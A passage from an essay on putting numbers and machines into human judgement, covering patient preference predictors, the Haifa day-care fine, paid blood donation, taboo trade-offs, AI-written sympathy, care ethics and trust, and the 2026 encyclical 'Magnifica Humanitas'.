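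Some statistics also misrepresent what patients want. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A patient may refuse to sign such an order because she fears that doctors will neglect her if she does. A model trained on these records would treat her refusal as a wish to be resuscitated, even though it came from distrust.

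*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the P4 can't meet the objection by using the patient's own words. If Helen wrote in her emails what she thought about ventilators, her family can read them, and they will learn more from the originals, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and whether she was joking. If the emails contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns from its general training. It might predict that she would refuse life support because she ordered Chinese food and watched horror films, and people like that tend to refuse it. That prediction is again based on a group statistic, although it is written in Helen's style. Marchegiani would use AI only to find relevant passages and show them to the family word for word.

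Some evidence suggests that the general training matters. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) compared treatment recommendations from several language models. For the same cardiology patient, GPT-5.2's recommendation scored 4.0 for aggressiveness and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scored 2.0. The study tested recommendations rather than predictions and used only two cases. Still, two P4s built on different models might well predict different choices for Helen on questions her emails didn't cover.

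Marchegiani's two cases don't quite cover everything. Helen may have left hundreds of remarks about hospitals, independence and her brother's illness, none of which is enough on its own to show what she would choose. A model might combine them better than a grieving family could, but nobody has shown that it would, and the family would have trouble checking. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could give its reasons, and imagine one citing a 1990 email in which a man called John said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. The email is what makes this a good reason, so the example rather supports Marchegiani.

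### Preferences that change with illness

Healthy people are often wrong about what they would accept when ill. They may rate life with a ventilator or feeding tube too low, as Oregon's respondents seem to have done with disability. A predictor trained on their answers would then reproduce their mistakes along with their values, and predicting those answers more accurately wouldn't correct the mistakes.

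Earp and colleagues reply that relatives and advance directives have the same problem, and that a P4 could at least use data from the past few weeks, while a directive may be many years old. That comparison is fair for someone who fell ill slowly, but Helen was well until yesterday and had never had a stroke when she wrote her most recent emails.

Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences that patients held when they were last autonomous, though they think doctors should also consider any wishes a patient can still express. The difference between the two matters most in dementia. A man who used to say he would rather die than live in a care home may now seem to enjoy his days there. Even if his doctors could predict perfectly what he would once have chosen, they would still have to decide whether it should outweigh what he seems to want now.

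### Who gets to decide

Starke and Jox doubted that a predictor could remain only an aid. They thought that if it had proved more accurate than surrogates, surrogates would hardly be able or allowed to ignore it, so its predictions would in practice determine the decision. Other critics fear that an exhausted family would find a single number hard to resist, or that relatives who disagreed with it would have to prove their case.

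Earp and colleagues answer that families could choose not to see the prediction, that human surrogates should remain responsible, and that doctors already expect relatives to explain themselves. They add that a disagreement with the prediction might reveal that a surrogate was acting on her own needs. That could be true of Clare, and it would be worth finding out gently. But predictors score about 70 per cent on survey questions, against 68 per cent for relatives in other studies, and these results don't justify overruling her. For now, the danger is that people will defer to predictors more than their accuracy warrants.

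Leaving everything to the family can harm them too. In 2011, Wendler and Rid reviewed 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates. At least a third had suffered from the experience, most often with stress, guilt or doubt about whether they had chosen correctly, and HealthDay reports that the effects could last for months or years. According to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*, knowing which treatment fitted the patient's preferences most often eased the burden. An 80 per cent estimate would still leave doubt, and it could make things worse for a daughter who goes against it. But it might have helped S's husband and parents, who had only their own conflicting guesses.

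Surrogates seem to want the information a predictor would give them while keeping control of the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 of whom liked the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

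Patients strongly support predictors too, according to earlier research that the interviewers cite. But as well as the right treatment, patients want to spare their families distress and keep them involved. In 2000 Christina Puchalski and others reported that in each of two groups of seriously ill or elderly Americans, more than 70 per cent said that if they lost the ability to decide, they would rather have their family and doctor make resuscitation decisions than have their own stated preferences followed.

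This result complicates substituted judgement. Helen may have had a preference about ventilators and a stronger one about who should decide. If she would have wanted to leave the decision to Clare, then a doctor who overrules Clare because of the 80 per cent is not doing what Helen would have chosen, even if the model is right about the ventilator.

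## Fines at day-care centres and payment for blood

Predicting what Helen would have wanted doesn't change what she would have wanted, even if the prediction is wrong. But putting a price or score on an obligation may change how people treat it. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which a fine for lateness seems to have made parents late more often.

### A fine of ten shekels

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. If a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the contract specified no consequence for the parent. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour,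 so the fine was small but not trivial. The six centres cancelled the fine twelve weeks later without giving a reason. The other four centres never had a fine.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before (weeks 1–4) | Fine in force (weeks 5–16) | After (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The number of late pickups rose for about a month after the fine began, settled at around 18.5 a week, and barely changed when the fine was cancelled. Even at that level, parents collected their children on time roughly nine times out of ten.

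One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations was that the fine changed how parents saw the teacher who stayed behind. They had seen her as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse, but now she was providing a service at a known price, and they could buy as much of it as they liked without feeling guilty. This doesn't explain why parents were still late after the fine was removed, so Gneezy and Rustichini added a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admitted that needing three norms to explain three facts was not ideal.

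The other explanation involves no change in anyone's morals. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing the child's place. When the centre charged them 10 shekels, they concluded that its owner was mild and would do nothing worse. They still knew this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become punctual again. Gneezy and Rustichini modelled this as a game between parents and an owner who may be severe or mild, and the model predicts the whole pattern. They also pointed out that one more late parent causes little extra trouble if the teacher already has to stay for other children, so lateness may sustain itself once it has spread.

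They concluded that their data could not refute either of the main explanations. Under the second, the parents may never have felt much obligation to be on time, although people usually cite the experiment as proof that a price drives out a sense of obligation. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by telling parents truthfully, before introducing any fine, that nothing happens to latecomers. If the fine still made parents arrive late more often, the reason could not be that it had taught them something about the owner.

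The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In a passage that Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment at ten centres whose managers had agreed to answer Rubinstein's questions. Lateness again went up with the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. Records for each family showed that lateness increased most among those who had been late most often to begin with. These results are reassuring, though the same two economists ran both studies. People in an online survey who imagined being the parents said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended, but people may be poor judges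 of how they would behave.

Fines often deter. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Those drivers already knew that running a red light was a punishable offence, so a higher fine could hardly have led them to treat a favour as a purchase. Gneezy and Rustichini also thought that a large enough fine would have worked in Haifa. Their result is therefore best taken as a warning about introducing a small charge where people had relied on goodwill.

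Their title also equates fines with prices. Migotti argues in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* that penalties are not prices, even though both attach costs to actions. A parent who pays for an extra half-hour of care is entitled to it, whereas a parent who pays a fine has still done something the centre asked her not to do, and the centre can reasonably complain if she does it every day. Parents in Haifa may have stopped seeing this difference, but it wouldn't follow that they no longer owed the teacher anything.

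### Titmuss and Arrow on selling blood

Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, had made a more ambitious argument about prices in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, which depended mostly on paid ones. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) summarise his case in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*. People who sell blood have a reason to hide drug use and infections, because they could lose the sale if they told the truth. Paid blood was also more expensive, partly because more of it went to waste. Above all, he thought a market limited people's freedom to give out of concern for others' needs. Niza and colleagues say Titmuss did not predict that payment would reduce the amount of blood donated, though many writers credit him with that prediction.

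The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1972. He accepted that safety was a real problem, since a seller knows more about his own health than the buyer does. But he couldn't see how a market made anyone less free, because anyone who wanted to give blood for nothing could still do so, and other people gained the option of selling it. He also thought that altruism was scarce and that societies should save it for cases where markets fail.

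The philosopher Peter Singer defended Titmuss the following year. He argued that if nobody can buy blood, a donor gives a stranger something that only other people's generosity can provide, whereas if blood is for sale, the donor merely saves someone the cost of buying it. This answers Arrow's question by identifying a kind of gift that a market removes even though everyone may still donate. It doesn't settle how much that loss matters if a market would also save patients who would die without blood.

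### What happens when donors get something

Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested whether payment puts donors off. They asked 262 students in Gothenburg who were not already donors to take the health examination that Sweden requires before anyone can give blood. Of those offered no payment, 43 per cent agreed, compared with 33 per cent of those offered 50 kronor (about $7) and 44 per cent of those who could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 153 women, though, payment cut the figure from 52 to 30 per cent, and the charity option raised it to 53. Among the 109 men, about a third agreed in every group.

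Anyone who takes 50 kronor can give it away later, so the charity option should have made no difference if payment had simply spoiled the private satisfaction of helping. Mellström and Johannesson suggest that people want others to see that they are generous, which is harder to show when they take money and easier when they publicly give it up. If so, the women may have cared more than the men about how others saw them, but not necessarily more about patients.

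Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare women with men, and they had too few participants to do it well. An ethics committee also made them announce the subject in advance, which probably attracted students who were already interested in giving blood. Niza and colleagues note that larger studies have not found the same difference between women and men.

In field studies of real donors, rewards have mostly increased donations. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013), in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, reviewed research on 19 rewards, ranging from T-shirts to a paid day off work. All but one, a free cholesterol test, raised donations, and more valuable rewards had larger effects. According to the passage quoted in Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*, the rewards had no detectable effect on safety in the 15 cases with data, and no after-effects on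 donations once they ended.

Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) describes a trial with about 100,000 donors, who became more likely to give as the value of the gift card rose from $5 to $10 and $15. Goette and Stutzer's *Blood Donations and Incentives* reports a trial with more than 10,000 previous donors, in which lottery tickets worked particularly well on less motivated people. Lacetera and Macis, in *Time for Blood* (2012), studied donors who were entitled to paid leave and found that they went on giving more often after they lost the entitlement. This is evidence against the idea that the reward destroyed their willingness to give without one. However, part of the increase measured in such studies may come from donors who skip a nearby blood drive to attend one with a gift.

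Niza and colleagues pooled five randomised trials and reached a gloomier conclusion. They estimated that rewards multiplied the odds of donating by 1.22 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63), and took this as support for Titmuss's claim that paying for blood is inefficient. But the interval runs from a slight fall in the odds to a substantial rise, so the pooled result doesn't show whether rewards work. The individual field studies are more informative, though the people who wrote the favourable review ran several of them.

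The rewards in these studies were quite different from the trade that Titmuss attacked. Macis, writing on a World Bank blog, points out that the organisers did not present them as payment and usually gave them to donors just for turning up. Someone who gets a gift card even if the nurse sends him away has little reason to lie about his health. The studies therefore provide little evidence about people who depend on selling their blood for cash.

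More recent evidence comes from three Chinese provinces that gave frequent donors non-cash rewards such as free bus travel and outpatient consultations. BMJ Group's *Findings from China show promise and could be applied in other countries* reports that donations had risen by 7.7 per cent by the end of the fifth year, with no significant change in the proportion of donors who passed health screening. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed. *Blood donor incentives across 63 countries* (Graf, Oteng-Attakora and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of those countries used financial incentives, although the World Health Organization recommends unpaid donation.

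Titmuss's worry about safety therefore applies mainly to cash sales, especially where laboratories can't screen blood well. His moral argument holds only in a narrower form than he gave it. A material reward need not turn a gift into a sale, since people can evidently accept a T-shirt or a day off as thanks and still think of themselves as giving. But whether donations rise or fall doesn't settle whether a country should let its poorest citizens earn a living by selling blood.

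### Who asks for a number

In "Commensuration as a Social Process" (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens argued that turning different qualities into amounts of one measure, such as a price or a score, takes a great deal of work and changes what people pay attention to. Officials have to choose categories, collect figures and persuade others to use them. Afterwards people can easily ignore whatever the measure leaves out, and they start weighing things against each other that nobody used to compare, as happened with dental caps and emergency surgery in Oregon.

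Espeland studied a plan to build a dam in Arizona that would have flooded land belonging to the Yavapai people of Fort McDowell. Federal planners wanted to include the community's losses when they compared the alternatives, and some worked hard to do so fairly. Many Yavapai objected to the comparison itself. They regarded the land as part of who they were, and haggling over its value would have meant treating it as something they might sell. A better estimate could not have answered this objection. But the planners could reasonably reply that the government might have ignored any loss they left out of the comparison.

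In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that officials often rely heavily on numbers because outsiders don't trust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict rules for cost-benefit analysis while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. French state engineers were just as good at calculating, but they belonged to a secure elite and could use more discretion. Leading British actuaries, who were similarly confident, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could replace an experienced man's judgement of whether an insurance company was sound.

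If Porter is right, people may accept a number that is not very accurate because it limits what an official can do. That is a good reason to accept it where people fear favouritism, as a patient's family might. But once a formula protects officials from criticism, they have little reason to depart from it when it produces a bad result. The British actuaries' argument was also convenient for them, since it kept outsiders from inspecting their work.

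### Refusing to weigh a life against money

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied trade-offs that people think nobody should even consider. In an experiment published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could use a million dollars to pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend it on other hospital needs. Tetlock called this a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against something ordinary. Other participants read about a tragic trade-off, in which the administrator could save only one of two boys.

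Participants thought better of him for taking a long time to decide in the tragic case, but worse of him for it in the taboo case, even if he eventually chose to save the boy. They seem to have felt that a decent person would have seen at once that he should save the boy. People who had only read about taboo trade-offs also became more willing to support a moral cause afterwards, as if they felt tainted by having thought about them.

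These reactions help to explain why the Oregon list caused such anger, and why politicians avoid saying how much they would spend to save a life. They don't show that the trade-offs are wrong. The administrator's "other hospital needs" might include equipment that would save several children. He would then face a tragic choice between lives, which the experimenters had described in financial terms. An administrator who wanted his staff to admire him would choose the boy quickly, without finding out whether the money could save more children. Still, the participants were not being silly, because we learn something about people from what they are prepared to consider. Most of us would think less of a friend who paused to work out what he could get for betraying us.

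The sociologist Viviana Zelizer found that a taboo of this sort can disappear. In *Morals and Markets* (1979), she asked why life insurance sold so badly in the United States in the early nineteenth century, when insurance for ships and buildings was doing well. She argued that many people thought it sacrilegious to put a price on a death. Some saw life insurance as a bet against God, and some widows regarded the payment as blood money. Sales rose sharply in the 1840s, after insurers, with help from some clergymen, had begun to present a policy as a duty that a good husband and father owed to his family. By the end of the century, a man who died without a policy might seem to have neglected his children.

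This is strong evidence that putting a price on a death need not degrade it. A widow who received $2,000 did not conclude that her husband had been worth $2,000. The money was meant to pay the rent and feed the children after he died, and she could see the policy as something he had done for them. The fine in Haifa seemed to give parents permission to be late, but nobody thought a life-insurance policy gave them permission to let a man die.

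Zelizer's history doesn't show that every such taboo is a prejudice that people will get over. In the same decades, American slave owners insured the lives of the people they enslaved and collected the money when one of them died. The calculations were much the same as for a free man's policy. But the free man's policy was an act of care and the slave owner's was a further insult, because of who received the money and what each policy presupposed about the person who had died. We can't learn this difference from the premiums or from buyers' acceptance of both kinds of policy.

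### When a score replaces an aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a process in which a simplified version of a person's values comes to guide her decisions. Her values are rich and subtle at first, but she joins an institution or uses a device that offers a simpler version, usually a number, and she begins to follow that instead. This goes deeper than a hospital trying to improve its survival figures, because the hospital's doctors may still know that they want patients to recover. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up walking round the kitchen at midnight on a sore knee to raise the count. A student who loved history may start choosing courses that will protect her grades.

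Nguyen's objection would apply even to a fairly accurate score. Working out what health or a good education means for her is part of the student's own life, and she has handed this over to people who designed a measure for other purposes. They needed something that thousands of strangers could record in the same way, so they had to leave out most of what was particular to her. His case rests more on examples and argument than on experiments, and it is hard to say how common full capture is. Plenty of people use a step counter for a month to form a habit and then stop using it. The test is probably whether someone notices when the score conflicts with her original aim, and what she does then.

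Institutions can be captured too. Espeland and the sociologist Michael Sauder interviewed staff at American law schools about the rankings published by *U.S. News & World Report*. The rankings gave weight to applicants' test scores, so schools moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to those with high scores. Some gave their graduates temporary jobs to improve their employment figures. Deans who thought the rankings were a poor measure still had to follow them, because applicants, employers and donors did. A dean who ignored the rankings could lose students and then her job, so she could not give them up as easily as a person can give up a step counter.

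In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue that organisations now rank individuals throughout their lives, using records of what they buy, pay and click on. They accept that this has had benefits. American credit scores opened up borrowing to many people whom loan officers used to turn away, often because of their race or sex. But because a score is based on a person's own conduct, people with high scores feel they have earned their cheaper loans, and people with low scores seem to have only themselves to blame.

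A credit score is a prediction of whether someone will repay a loan, not a judgement of their character. A woman may have a low score because she is careless with money or because she borrowed to pay for her mother's cancer treatment, and the prediction could be equally accurate in both cases. The reason may not matter to a lender who only wants his money back, but a landlord who wants to know whether she is a responsible person would have to ask her.

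## Comfort from a machine: care, trust and having something at stake

The landlord who reads a credit score wants to know what the applicant is like, and people who receive sympathy often want to know the same about the sender. Suppose that Helen, the stroke patient, dies, and her daughter Clare gets a message: "I'm so sorry. I keep thinking of you sitting with her all those nights." It comforts her, but a week later she learns that a language model wrote it. This discovery shouldn't matter much if sympathy is only a way of making people feel better, because the message had already done that.

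### The same words under different labels

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a complicated situation in their lives and sent each of them a reply. Some replies came from a person and others from an AI system, and the labels saying which were sometimes false. People felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones, but they felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. These effects seem to have cancelled out. According to a later paper, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were correct.

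Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote every reply, and the studies varied only whether it was labelled as human or AI. Participants who believed that a human had written their reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions, than those who believed it came from AI. Ratings fell if participants suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human had used AI.

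The effect is modest. A student's plan to repeat the first study, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, puts it at 0.34 of a standard deviation, in a sample of about 800. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, then about 60 per cent of the time, someone who believes a human wrote the reply will rate it higher than someone who believes AI wrote it. If the label made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent.

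The researchers in these experiments decided who got which kind of reply, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first of their four studies, 152 people imagined a series of misfortunes, such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. After each one, they picked a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and got a reply that really came from that source. They picked the human deck 57 per cent of the time, but rated the AI's replies, written by ChatGPT-4o, almost 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought more effort had gone into them. A second study, with 196 students, had similar results.

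The human replies were not very strong competition. Five undergraduate research assistants had each written forty replies to invented situations, and writing so many could strain anyone's sympathy. For the third study, Wenger and colleagues used replies from trained crisis responders and from other people whose writing had impressed earlier raters. The AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points, and participants chose the human deck 62 per cent of the time. Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who expected little from AI contributed fewer ratings of it. In the last study, 148 people described situations from their own lives and received replies written for them. Wenger and colleagues report the same overall pattern across their samples: people preferred to hear from humans but rated the AI's replies more highly.

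The preference for humans is moderate. People in the first three studies chose AI about four times in ten, though some of them may just have been curious. The preference does seem robust, since *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, reports that people still prefer human empathy when they have to wait for it.

### Is the drop a bias?

The simplest argument that people are biased against comfort labelled as AI is that the words are the same under either label. The label can also affect judgements that have little to do with sympathy. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 less reliable when they thought it came from AI. The advice was equally reliable under either label, though a reader who can't check medical advice may reasonably care where it came from.

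Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, ask how expressions of empathy make people feel, and argue that AI's could improve human welfare without the biases that affect human empathy. People sympathise more readily with their families than with strangers, and they get tired. A machine can also be easier to talk to. One participant in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man whose father had died, said he opened up more to ChatGPT because he didn't feel he was being a burden. He would have lost that chance to open up if a prejudice against words written by a machine had kept him away.

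Anat Perry, who worked on the Rubin experiments, thinks the drop reflects something real. Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that genuine empathy helps the recipient judge how close the other person is and how committed they will be in future. A friend who writes to Clare late at night during a busy week will probably still answer the phone next month. Clare can infer much less from a message that took no effort to produce. Perry's conference talk *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) reported experiments in which the effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they felt.

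This explains why Clare would be hurt, but it fits the experiments less well. Participants had no reason to expect further help from the stranger who had supposedly written to them, so they couldn't learn much about the future from the reply. They may have been relying on a habit that is sensible in other situations. Another difficulty for Perry is that Wenger's participants thought AI had made more effort, even though they knew which replies came from AI. They may have been judging how much work the text would have taken a person.

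Rubin and colleagues found that the drop came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feelings and care, which is a better reason to think that it isn't just prejudice. "My heart aches for you" is a claim about the writer and is false if the writer feels nothing, whereas "Three weeks without proper sleep would exhaust anyone" is about Clare's situation and is equally true whoever writes it. If machines don't have such feelings, someone who thinks less of the first sentence after learning that a machine wrote it has corrected a mistake. The label effect is therefore probably a mixture, since the lower rating for reliable medical advice looks like a bias and the lower rating for a declaration of shared grief looks sensible.

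### What care requires

An approach called the ethics of care gives a more general account of what a satisfied recipient might be missing. It starts from relationships like those between parent and child or nurse and patient, and treats care as attention to a particular person and a response to what that person needs. In *Caring* (1984), the American philosopher Nel Noddings gave a definition with two conditions. W and X are in a caring relation if and only if

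1. W cares for X, and
2. X recognises that W cares for X.

To meet the first condition, W has to be open to X's situation as X experiences it, and has to be moved to act for X's sake. The second makes the relation depend on X recognising that W cares. A son who keeps sending his mother money when she wants a visit may mean well, but she doesn't experience it as care, so the relation is incomplete. Feeling cared for isn't enough either. If nobody was attending to Clare, she falsely believed that someone cared for her, rather than recognising that someone did.

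The political theorist Joan Tronto paid more attention to the work involved. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) she divided care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work competently, and seeing how the person responds. For example, a neighbour sees that Clare's curtains have been closed for three days, decides he ought to do something, brings food she can eat, and asks later whether it helped. The experiments on sympathy test only a small part of this, because participants announced their need in advance and nobody had to follow up.

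On Tronto's account, a kind but incompetent nurse gives poor care, and a machine could do some of the work of caring, such as reminding Clare to eat. Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), also described care as a practice as well as a motive, and judged practices by whether they build relationships of mutual concern and trust. Seeing care as a practice helps with the hard case of a nurse at the end of a double shift who feels nothing when she says something kind and straightens a pillow. It would be harsh to deny that she is caring for the patient, because she is paying attention, has taken responsibility, and will come back if he rings.

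So a chatbot's lack of feeling may not be what disqualifies it. Some of its other differences from the nurse are practical, and engineers could remove them with software that contacts Clare the next day or alerts a relative if she stops answering. That would meet more of her needs, but it would still be unclear who, if anyone, had taken responsibility for her. A high rating from Clare wouldn't show that, or whether the help was good for her. A man whose drinking is getting worse, for example, may be happiest with messages that tell him not to worry.

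The main weakness of care ethics is that attention to particular people tends to go to whoever is nearby. Noddings accepted that we have no obligation to care, in her full sense, for distant people with whom we can't complete the relation, which many readers found unacceptable. Defenders of AI can add that a widower with no family may have to choose between a chatbot and nobody. A care ethicist can reply that someone should ask why he has nobody, and that a readily available chatbot makes it easier not to ask. Both points seem right, and he could use the chatbot while his neighbours or the council tried to reduce his isolation.

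### Trusting and relying

The philosopher Annette Baier drew a related distinction between trust and reliance in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours relied on him to set their clocks. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. Baier argued that to trust someone is to depend on their good will and accept that they could harm you if it failed. A person can therefore betray our trust, but a clock that stops does not, because it has no good will towards us.

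Clare can rely on a chatbot to produce kind sentences, and if it breaks down, she can complain as she would about a broken kettle. If she finds out that software generated a friend's messages, she may feel betrayed by the friend, but not by the software. Baier also proposed a test for whether a trusting relationship is morally sound, which is roughly whether it would survive each side knowing what the other was relying on. The friend's messages fail this test if they comforted Clare only because she thought the friend had written them. An openly labelled chatbot does much better, since Yin's participants felt as well heard by AI as by humans when they knew which had responded.

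Some philosophers doubt that trust depends on good will. Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet that commitment. A patient can trust a surgeon who dislikes him. On this view, Clare could trust the company behind a chatbot to keep its promises about her privacy, and the company could betray her, even if the program has no commitments.

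People also use moral judgements to decide whom to trust. In 2016 the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett published five studies of how people view others based on their answers to dilemmas in which one death would save several lives. Participants thought those who refused to sacrifice one person for many were more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them more in games played for money. A 2021 study by Everett, Crockett and many others, with almost 24,000 people in 22 countries, examined trust in leaders who took different positions on pandemic dilemmas. Participants trusted leaders less if they endorsed harming some people for a greater good, but more if they wanted to help everyone impartially, whatever their nationality, even though both positions are equally consequentialist.

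The willingness to sacrifice people seems to be what worries us. This makes sense, since a patient would be uneasy with a surgeon who thought it right to kill one person for the organs that five others needed. But a trusted person can be wrong, and the studies don't show that refusing is the right answer. They also concern people, whose stated principles give some indication of how they will behave. These experiments can't show whether a language model's written refusal indicates what it would do with real power.

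### Systems to which nothing matters

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which he dedicated to Haugeland. Extracts from a review by Maya Krishnan on the blog enowning (2020) trace his approach to Martin Heidegger's philosophy of human existence. Cantwell Smith distinguished judgement from "reckoning", the skilled calculation at which computers excel. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his description of judgement as dispassionate thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". His argument runs roughly as follows:

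1. To judge something, a system must treat its picture of the world as answerable to the world, so that when they conflict, the picture gives way.
2. It can do this only if the difference between being right and being wrong matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to existing computers.
4. So existing computers reckon but don't judge.

drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example. You tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, and just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for his own. The computer copies the file anyway. Cantwell Smith's complaint is that it can't distinguish that particular stick from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive". A programmer could have it check the serial number, but then it would be following a longer description, which a good enough forgery would also fit. A person might miss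 the swap too. The difference is supposed to be that once she found out, she would understand that her file was on the wrong stick, and she would mind.

The reviewer found much of this persuasive but couldn't tell where Cantwell Smith was describing a specific mechanism and where he was leaving room for a future theory. She also noticed that he wanted "judgement" to carry its everyday associations with wisdom and virtue. This is a difficulty, because caring about the truth is different from caring about people. An art forger has to care a great deal about the difference between a real Vermeer and an apparent one, but may have no concern for justice. So even if the argument shows what any judgement requires, it doesn't show what else is needed to judge well.

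### Death and what people value

One reason for thinking that nothing could matter to a computer is that it has no life to lose. Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler, writing about human beings, both argued that what we value depends on the fact that we die. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Williams discussed a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and finally refuses another dose. Williams thought this was due to the length of her life, not just her temperament. Desires, such as to finish a book or see a child grow up, give people reason to go on living. Someone whose character never changed would eventually run out of such desires, and if her character changed enough to supply new ones, it would be unclear why she should now care about that future life as her own.

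Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that valuing something involves giving it priority over other things, which people need to do because their time is limited. Illness, danger and safety also matter to us the way they do because our lives can end. A being that couldn't die would have little use for most of these ideas, so it is hard to be sure it would value anything in much the way we do.

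John Martin Fischer replied to Williams that some pleasures, such as music and friendship, can be repeated indefinitely if they are suitably spaced. Scheffler faces a similar reply. Someone who lived forever could still miss a friend's wedding, which happens only once, and would still have to choose where to be that day. Valuing seems to need the possibility of losing something for good, and death is only the most important example of such a loss.

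Even if both philosophers were right, and an immortal being had little to value in its own life, it could still judge correctly what mortals have to lose, just as a male obstetrician can give excellent advice about labour. Shared mortality probably matters more for consolation than for judgement. When a friend who has buried her own mother tells Clare that the second month is harder than the first, part of the comfort is that the friend has been through it.

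### "Magnifica Humanitas"

The question of what AI systems are came up at the Vatican in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on protecting the human person in an age of AI. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) was signed on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. National Catholic Reporter (2026) reports that Leo XIV was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, and that Chris Olah, an atheist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat among the cardinals and theologians.

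Olah leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models. In his speech, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said the team finds "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he doesn't know what this means. A state can functionally mirror fear by having some of the same causes and effects, whether or not the system feels anything. So Olah's remark doesn't refute the premise that nothing matters to computers, and he presented no data in the speech, but it does mean that people who rely on the premise should argue for it instead of treating it as obvious.

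Olah also said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and other pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He wanted judges with less at stake, which seems the opposite of what Haugeland and Cantwell Smith recommend.

### The disinterested judge

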